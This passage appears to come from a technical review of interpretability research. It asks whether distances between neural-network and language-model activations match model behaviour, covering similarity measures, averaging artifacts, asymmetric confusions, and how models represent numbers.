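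One objection is that "bias" is the wrong word, since the differences in strength are real and have effects. For instance, new classifiers trained on these representations relied more on the easy feature when both features were good predictors. Lampinen and colleagues are sympathetic to this objection, and say their main concern is the biased inferences that researchers draw. The choice of word doesn't affect a test of geometry against behaviour, because the distances fail to match the outputs either way.

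### Calculating with encrypted numbers

The 2025 paper's extreme example is homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with data without decrypting them. A small version of a scheme that van Dijk and colleagues published in 2010 shows how it works. The person encrypting the data chooses a secret odd number, say 1,001, and encrypts each binary digit by adding a small even number and a multiple of 1,001. The digit 1 might become 7 × 1,001 + 6 + 1 = 7,014, and another 1 might become 4 × 1,001 + 10 + 1 = 4,015. Dividing their sum, 11,029, by 1,001 leaves a remainder of 18. This is even, so the decrypted result is 0, which is correct because 1 + 1 is even. Anyone can add the encrypted numbers, but only someone who knows the secret number can read the result.

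This calculation is a two-digit version of the hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, and distances between the encrypted numbers give no useful information about it. For example, 7,014, an encryption of 1, is 1 away from 7,013, an encryption of 0, but 2,999 away from the other encryption of 1. A system could therefore compute reliably even when its representations' nearest neighbours are unrelated to them in content.

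Computing on encrypted data is a worst case, and there is no evidence here that trained networks do anything like it. Lampinen and colleagues note that such calculations are too slow for many practical uses, which may hint at why learned systems tend to have simpler formats. The logits passed to the softmax are a linear function of the final activation, so a network that worked in an encrypted format would have to decrypt its answer before the last layer, though its intermediate layers could stay encrypted.

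### Similarity scores and the arrangement of neurons

Two networks can also have the same distances between stimuli while their individual neurons respond differently. If a network's activations are put in a table with a row for each stimulus and a column for each neuron, representational similarity analysis compares the rows. Comparing the columns instead shows which neurons respond alike. For example, if one neuron responds only to cats and another only to dogs, the two stimuli might have the activations (1,0) and (0,1). Rotating both points by 45 degrees gives (0.71,0.71) and (−0.71,0.71). The distance between them is still 1.41, but each neuron now responds to both animals.

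In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed the columns. They trained 20 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, and another 20 with a second objective that rewarded similar responses among neurons with the same preferred digit. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5 per cent. They then measured how similar the modified networks were to the ordinary ones.

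| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with grouped neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Representational similarity analysis | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Fit after the best rotation (Procrustes) | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity in the arrangement of neurons | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred images | 0.318 | 0.282 |

The first three measures compare stimuli, and none of them changed significantly. The fourth treats each neuron as a point and uses the Gromov–Wasserstein distance to compare the shapes that the neurons form. This distance fell by almost half. In the networks with grouped neurons, neurons that preferred the same digit were more strongly connected to each other.

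The distances between stimuli really were much the same across the networks, as the similarity scores indicated, so a claim that those distances match the network's behaviour would still hold. But the scores can't show that two networks work in the same way, and Bertram and colleagues draw the limit in about the same place. Their statement that the networks have fundamentally different internal architectures seems too strong, because several of the differences in how neurons contributed to the answers were small. The networks behaved the same on ordinary test images but slightly differently on blurred ones, so a broader test of behaviour might have told them apart without examining their internals.

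Bertram and colleagues selected small groups of neurons from recordings of the mouse retina and visual cortex, and from several larger models. A well-chosen group of about 5 per cent of the neurons was often enough to reach nearly the maximum similarity to the whole population. Groups spread across all kinds of neuron scored about as well as groups concentrated in a few kinds, except on the accuracy of guessing a stimulus from its nearest neighbours. In one set of recordings, that accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.20 when the selection was concentrated. A neighbour test can therefore detect some differences that correlations miss.

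### Claiming only what the evidence can distinguish

If several internal arrangements fit the same evidence, one response is to claim only what they have in common. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule. Researchers should state the exact quantity they want to know, the interventions that would reveal it, and the equivalence class, which is the set of explanations their evidence cannot tell apart. The paper compares the problem to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, but respond differently to a magnet.

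Under this rule, a researcher can't distinguish the stretched network from the original by its outputs, or by steering if the steering vector is stretched in the same way as the activations. The researcher can distinguish them by reading the activations or by adding noise of a fixed size. Someone who has compared only the outputs of two models can therefore claim, at most, that their final activations agree up to a linear change. Researchers can still report distances measured in one model as facts about that model.

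Joshi and colleagues also distinguish three levels of evidence. A correlation between internal and output distances is an association. Steering is an intervention, so it supports a claim about what happens on average under the conditions tested. A claim about how a model would have answered a particular prompt if a certain activation had been different is counterfactual, and it needs further assumptions about what stays fixed. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They attribute this more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes".

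How small the equivalence class must be depends on the purpose. In Joshi and colleagues' scheme, telling two categories apart requires only that flat boundaries stay flat, as they do under any invertible linear change. Steering requires the researcher to identify the group of directions that belongs to a concept, and editing a single fact requires the individual directions. Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 for a more pragmatic standard, under which a method is good if it succeeds at well-chosen test tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is evidence about other tasks only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test and fail elsewhere. This seems right for a model that will receive unfamiliar inputs, but less important for one whose use closely resembles the test.

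The identifiability theorem gives the exact equivalence class at the final layer, but researchers usually look for geometry at intermediate layers, where the rule is harder to follow. There they can list some members of the class, such as networks with rescaled neurons, but they have no theorem for determining when the list is complete.

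## When representations or behaviour lack a single fixed geometry

Even after researchers choose one network, one layer and one distance measure, they may not have a single table of distances to test. A word's activation changes with the text around it. A model may mistake Friday for Saturday more often than Saturday for Friday. A very confident model makes almost no mistakes to compare. One set of activations can also encode several relations at once. A better procedure solves some of these problems, but others limit what a test can show.

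### A cloud of activations for each word

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, treat a concept as a cloud of points, with one point for each context in which the word appears. They studied 23 language models from six families, with between 0.4 and 32 billion parameters. They recorded each word's activation in a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", and in five others, such as one about the sensory properties of the thing named. If *r*(*w*, *τ*) is the activation for word *w* in prompt *τ*, and *τ*₀ is the neutral prompt, the word's displacement is

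$$\phi(w,\tau)=r(w,\tau)-r(w,\tau_0)$$

If every word had the same displacement, the distances between words would stay the same, but displacements differed across the roughly 1,000 words in the study. The directions of these displacements had a lot in common but were far from identical. A typical displacement pointed 38 to 50 degrees away from the average direction, compared with 90 degrees for random directions. Words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move less than others, and concrete words moved in more uniform directions than abstract ones, though both correlations were modest.

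Hu and colleagues suggest that concepts are stable because the relations among them stay consistent across contexts. But most of their evidence shows agreement between models. For most pairs of models, the CKA between their activations for the same words in the same contexts was above 0.7, and the displacements in one model helped predict those in another. Two models could agree this well even if every change of context completely rearranged the concepts in both. A direct test would compare the distances between concepts in a single model across two contexts.

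In an earlier study, *The Representational Geometry of Number*, the same researchers (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) put the numbers 1 to 9 into sentences about quantity, order, arithmetic and other tasks. They shifted, rotated and rescaled the activations from one task to fit those from another. The remaining error averaged about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when they shuffled the numbers. Activations from different tasks varied in largely different directions, but the relations among the numbers were similar. Activations from sentences about whether a number is odd or prime matched those from the other tasks less well.

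Contexts can also change the relations themselves, as in the prompts that scrambled the days of the week. David and Fomin asked 36 kinds of question about their family trees of arbitrary nouns. The question accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in where the activations lay, but the nouns kept much the same arrangement relative to one another, with a correlation of 0.70. A researcher who tested some nouns mainly with one question and others mainly with another would therefore be measuring differences between the questions. The researcher can prevent this by asking every question equally often about every noun, or by subtracting each question's average activation.

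Balancing the questions does not give the model a single geometry for weekdays. A claim about its weekday geometry therefore has to specify the kind of prompt it covers, which makes the claim weaker but still testable.

### Averages that create or hide a shape

Most of the experiments described so far average activations over prompts. This reduces noise, but the average may have a shape that no single prompt produces. For example, if one prompt is a question about whether days are longer than nights and another is about whether the sea is warm, the average of their activations may have a different shape from either.

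| Season | Day-length prompt | Sea-temperature prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Summer | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Autumn | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Winter | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) |

Each prompt splits the seasons into two pairs, and both seasons in a pair have the same activation. The seasons' average activations across prompts form a square in calendar order, with neighbouring seasons 1 apart and opposite seasons 1.41 apart. A researcher who saw only these averages would report a loop of seasons, although the activations don't form a loop on any single prompt.

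Averaging positions across prompts can also hide a loop. Suppose the four seasons lie at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) in one prompt, and at those positions with the signs reversed in another. The seasons form the same square in both prompts, with the same distances between them, but every season averages to (0, 0).

Calculating the distances for each prompt and then averaging them would recover the hidden square. The false square would remain, because in the first example neighbouring seasons would still average 1 apart and opposite seasons 2, so the researcher also has to check whether the shape appears within individual prompts. Single activations are noisier than averages, so a reasonable compromise is to average over different wordings of one question but not over different questions.

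Averaging can also hide differences between outputs. In the weekday study, Wurgaft and colleagues averaged the outputs for seven questions with the same answer. Suppose a model put all its probability on Wednesday for six of them and all of it on Thursday for the seventh. The average would be 86 per cent Wednesday and 14 per cent Thursday, which looks like mild uncertainty between neighbouring days, although no individual output showed any uncertainty.

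An averaged activation may also be one that no prompt can produce. Plisiecki (2026) makes a related point in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* about recovering a prompt from a model's internal states. Results on prompt recovery apply to states that came from actual prompts, not to averages of those states. Averages are therefore useful for summarising a cloud of activations, but a claim about what the model does on each question needs evidence from individual questions.

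### Behaviour that changes with the task

The choice of task can also change the geometry of a model's behaviour, as in the two word-association tasks of *From Associations to Activations*. In the forced-choice task, the model picked the two words most related to a given noun from a list of 16. It did this for 313 lists, which together included each of the other nouns once. In the free-association task, the model named five related words of its own, and the researchers repeated this 126 times.

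Forced choices matched the activations better than free answers did, although both tasks produced about 600 answers per noun. The researchers attribute the difference to the form of the data. Forced choices come from the same fixed set of words, so the answers for any two nouns are easy to compare. Free answers can be any word, so two nouns often share few answers even if the model treats them as similar.

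If this explanation is right, the poor match for free association is partly a measurement problem, and collecting more answers or grouping them better should improve the match. The tasks may also draw on different relations. Given "dog", the model might answer "leash" in free association but choose "wolf" as the more similar word. Either way, a claim about the match between geometry and behaviour has to specify the behavioural task.

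### Confusions that run mostly one way

A measure of distance must satisfy four conditions for any items *x*, *y* and *z*:

- the distance from an item to itself is zero
- the distance between two different items is positive
- the distance from *x* to *y* equals the distance from *y* to *x* (symmetry)
- the distance from *x* to *z* is at most the distance from *x* to *y* plus the distance from *y* to *z* (the triangle inequality)

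Straight-line distance and Hellinger distance satisfy all of them. In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky argued that human similarity judgements do not. In his best-known example, people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea. Tversky proposed that people compare features instead of positions in a space. If *A* and *B* are the features of two items *a* and *b*, the similarity of *a* to *b* is, in the notation of *Tversky Neural Networks* (2025),

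$$S(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A-B)-\beta f(B-A)$$

The first term measures the features *a* and *b* share, the second those only *a* has, and the third those only *b* has. The asymmetry comes from the unequal weights *α* and *β*, as *Semantic Conditional Similarity (SCS)* (2026) points out. Suppose someone knows four features of North Korea and eight of China, and the two countries share three of them. If *f* counts features, and *θ*, *α* and *β* are 1, 0.8 and 0.2, the similarity of North Korea to China is 1.2 and the similarity of China to North Korea is −1.2.

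The triangle inequality is harder to refute. *Similarity Field Theory* (2025) gives an example in which a lion is similar to a domestic cat and the cat is a typical household pet, but the lion is very unlike a pet. Distances of 1, 1 and 5 would violate the inequality, because 5 is more than 1 + 1. But adding 3 to each gives 4, 4 and 8, which satisfies it and keeps the same order. Such judgements can therefore be consistent with a claim about the ranking of distances, but not with a claim that distances are proportional.

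Researchers can ask language models for similarity judgements too, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Tversky's objection makes spatial accounts of such judgements controversial. A model's ordinary answers can also be asymmetric. Suppose it gives these probabilities:

| Right answer | Friday | Saturday | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Saturday | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.05 |

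The model puts 15 per cent on Saturday when the answer is Friday, but only 2 per cent on Friday when the answer is Saturday. The Hellinger distance between the two outputs is 0.67 in both directions, so this asymmetry is already lost when the outputs are compared with the activations. Even a perfect match between the output distances and the activation distances would be consistent with the opposite pattern of mistakes.

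The KL divergence depends on direction, but it does not measure which mistake is more common. It is 2.68 from Friday's output to Saturday's and 1.62 from Saturday's to Friday's. Treated as distances, these values would put Friday farther from Saturday than Saturday is from Friday, although the model gets Friday wrong more often. Keeping the table of confusions itself is simpler.

A model's general preference for some answers may explain the asymmetry. In a choice model that Roger Shepard and Duncan Luce developed in the 1950s and 1960s, the probability of answering *j* when the right answer is *i* is proportional to *b*ⱼ*s*ᵢⱼ. Here *b*ⱼ is a bias towards answer *j*, and *s*ᵢⱼ is a symmetric similarity that equals 1 for an item and itself. The similarity can then be calculated without knowing the biases:

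$$s_{ij}=\sqrt{\frac{p(j\mid i)\,p(i\mid j)}{p(i\mid i)\,p(j\mid j)}}$$

In the example, the similarity is 0.063, and a bias of about three to one towards Saturday explains the asymmetry. With only two days, some bias can explain any asymmetry. With three, the model makes a prediction that could fail. For Friday, Saturday and Sunday,

$$p(\text{Sat}\mid\text{Fri})\,p(\text{Sun}\mid\text{Sat})\,p(\text{Fri}\mid\text{Sun})=p(\text{Fri}\mid\text{Sat})\,p(\text{Sat}\mid\text{Sun})\,p(\text{Sun}\mid\text{Fri})$$

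If this holds for every set of three days, researchers can compare the activations with the symmetric similarities and report the biases separately. If it fails, distances between activations can match at most the symmetric part of the behaviour, and researchers should state that limit when they claim a match.

### Outputs that are almost certain

The table uses two invented models to show how much a model's confidence compresses the distances between its outputs. The less confident model puts 60 per cent of its probability on the right day, 12 per cent on each neighbour, 5 per cent on each day two steps away and 3 per cent on each day three steps away. The other puts 99.9 per cent on the right day and divides the remainder in the same proportions. The last two columns give the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the right day's probability to the wrong day's.

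| Steps apart | Hellinger, 60% right | Hellinger, 99.9% right | Log-odds, 60% right | Log-odds, 99.9% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.982 | 1.61 | 8.11 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.988 | 2.48 | 8.99 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.991 | 3.00 | 9.50 |

The Hellinger distances have the same ranking in both models, but in the confident one they all fall within 0.009 of each other. If that model's probability of confusing two neighbouring days fell by less than 0.02 percentage points, those days would look as far apart as days two steps apart. A researcher who could see only the model's answers, without their probabilities, would need over 3,000 answers to expect a single mistake involving a particular neighbour.

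Log-odds avoid this compression. The confident model's log-odds are all 6.5 higher than the other model's, so the differences within each set of values are the same. But the ratios differ, so at most one of the two models could have log-odds proportional to a given set of activation distances. Researchers using log-odds should therefore test whether they match activation distances up to a scale factor and an added constant, which is a weaker condition than a scaled isometry. In the example, confusions are symmetric, and the log-odds are −log *s*ᵢⱼ from the choice model.

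Log-odds also give great weight to tiny probabilities. The difference between 0.0125 and 0.0075 per cent counts about as much as the difference between 5 and 3 per cent, although it barely affects the model's output. Very small probabilities may reflect how common a word is overall, or rounding in the computation. Researchers could check whether the ranking stays the same across different wordings before relying on it.

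Harder questions produce more mistakes, so they provide more to compare. Ceiling accuracy had left several of Cacioli's predictions about number boundaries untestable, and it caused a similar problem in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*. In the registered intervention, models compared numbers written as digits and were right over 97 per cent of the time, which left little room for a change in activations to affect the answers. A later, exploratory test used comparisons such as "three dozen" with "twenty-eight", which Llama 3 8B got right 79 per cent of the time. Moving an activation at layer 5 along the direction for numerical size changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as moving it in random directions.

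At layer 23, where the distances between numbers best fitted the expected logarithmic spacing, the same intervention had only 1.2 times the effect of random directions. This result on the harder questions is evidence against the idea that the layer with the clearest geometry controls the answer. The later layers might, however, use size in a way that movement along one straight direction does not affect. Harder questions are also a different context, so researchers need to measure activations on them as well, rather than reuse distances from the easy questions.

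### Several relations among the same numbers

Two numbers can be close in value but share no digits, like 199 and 200, or differ in only one digit but be far apart in value, like 100 and 200. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) tested which of these relations language models use when they judge similarity. They asked six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. They averaged the ratings for the two orders of each pair, so their results cannot show whether order affected the ratings.

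They tried to explain the ratings with two distances. Edit distance is the smallest number of digits one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one number into the other. The size distance is essentially

$$d(x,y)=1-e^{-\lvert\log x-\log y\rvert}$$

which is one minus the smaller number divided by the larger. The table shows how much of the variation in the ratings each distance explained, averaged over the models. In two versions of the prompt, the researchers used a programmer's notation to mark the numbers as integers or as strings of characters.

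| Prompt | Both distances | Size only | Digits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type not stated | 73% | 61% | 21% |
| Marked as integers | 72% | 65% | 16% |
| Marked as strings | 62% | 41% | 31% |

The models used both size and digits, and the prompt changed the balance between them without eliminating either. The shares explained by each cannot be added together, because numbers close in size often share digits.

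Marjieh and colleagues also trained two linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activation at the end of the rating prompt, one to predict size distance and the other to predict edit distance. On a large set of pairs, the first probe's predictions correlated at 0.92 with size distance and 0.39 with edit distance. The second probe's predictions correlated at 0.65 with edit distance and 0.53 with size distance. The activations therefore contained information about both distances. But this does not show that distances between the activations for individual numbers match the model's ratings, because each activation was for a pair of numbers and the researchers trained the probes on the theoretical distances instead of the ratings.

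The mixture also affected a practical choice. The researchers told the models that they needed a compound at 785 parts per million and asked which of two test tubes was closer, one at 685 or one at 791. Llama 3.1 8B chose the tube with the more similar digits in 37 per cent of such cases, and in 47 per cent when the numbers had five digits. GPT-4o did so in 0.02 and 0.41 per cent. A geometry based only on size would predict GPT-4o's choices well but get a large share of Llama's wrong.

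The relative influence of a number's size and its written form varies across models and methods. In the *Weber's Law* study, size accounted for 55 to 63 per cent of the variation in distances between activations, and the number of digits for 8 to 15 per cent. By contrast, *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) tested 24 models that turn a text into a single list of numbers, and found that in 19 of them similarity followed the written form of numbers more closely than their values. These results do not contradict each other, because the studies used different kinds of model and different measures of written form.

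When one set of activations encodes two relations, their relative strength determines which items are neighbours. Suppose consecutive numbers are 1 apart along one direction, and odd and even numbers are a distance *g* apart along a perpendicular direction. The distance from 4 to 5 is √(1 + *g*²), and the distance from 4 to 6 is 2. If *g* is 1, the nearest neighbours of 4 are 3 and 5. If *g* is 2, the nearest neighbours are 2 and 6. A nearest-neighbour test could therefore fail even though the activations contain a perfect number line.

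Researchers can try to separate the relations by finding a direction for each. In their study of the numbers 1 to 9, Hu and colleagues found that the direction separating odd from even numbers in Qwen2.5-Math was 88.8 degrees from the direction for size, while the direction separating prime from composite numbers was 68.8 degrees from the size direction. The angles are less informative than they look. The odd and even numbers from 1 to 9 both average 5, so the difference between the two groups should have little to do with size. The primes average 4.25 and the composites 6.75, so a direction from one group to the other will partly follow size. Also, two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost at right angles. A better control would divide the numbers into two arbitrary groups with equal averages and check whether they separate as clearly as odd and even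 numbers do.

A distance-based test can still work if researchers state all the candidate relations in advance. They could fit a weighted sum of size distance and edit distance to the activation distances, do the same for the model's ratings, and require the weights to agree. The list of relations has to be short, because with enough of them some weighted sum will fit any data. Researchers could also test whether the weights change together when the prompt changes. If marking numbers as strings increases the weight of edit distance in the ratings, it should also increase its weight in the activations. Marjieh and colleagues probed the activations only with the original prompt, so their results do not show whether it does.
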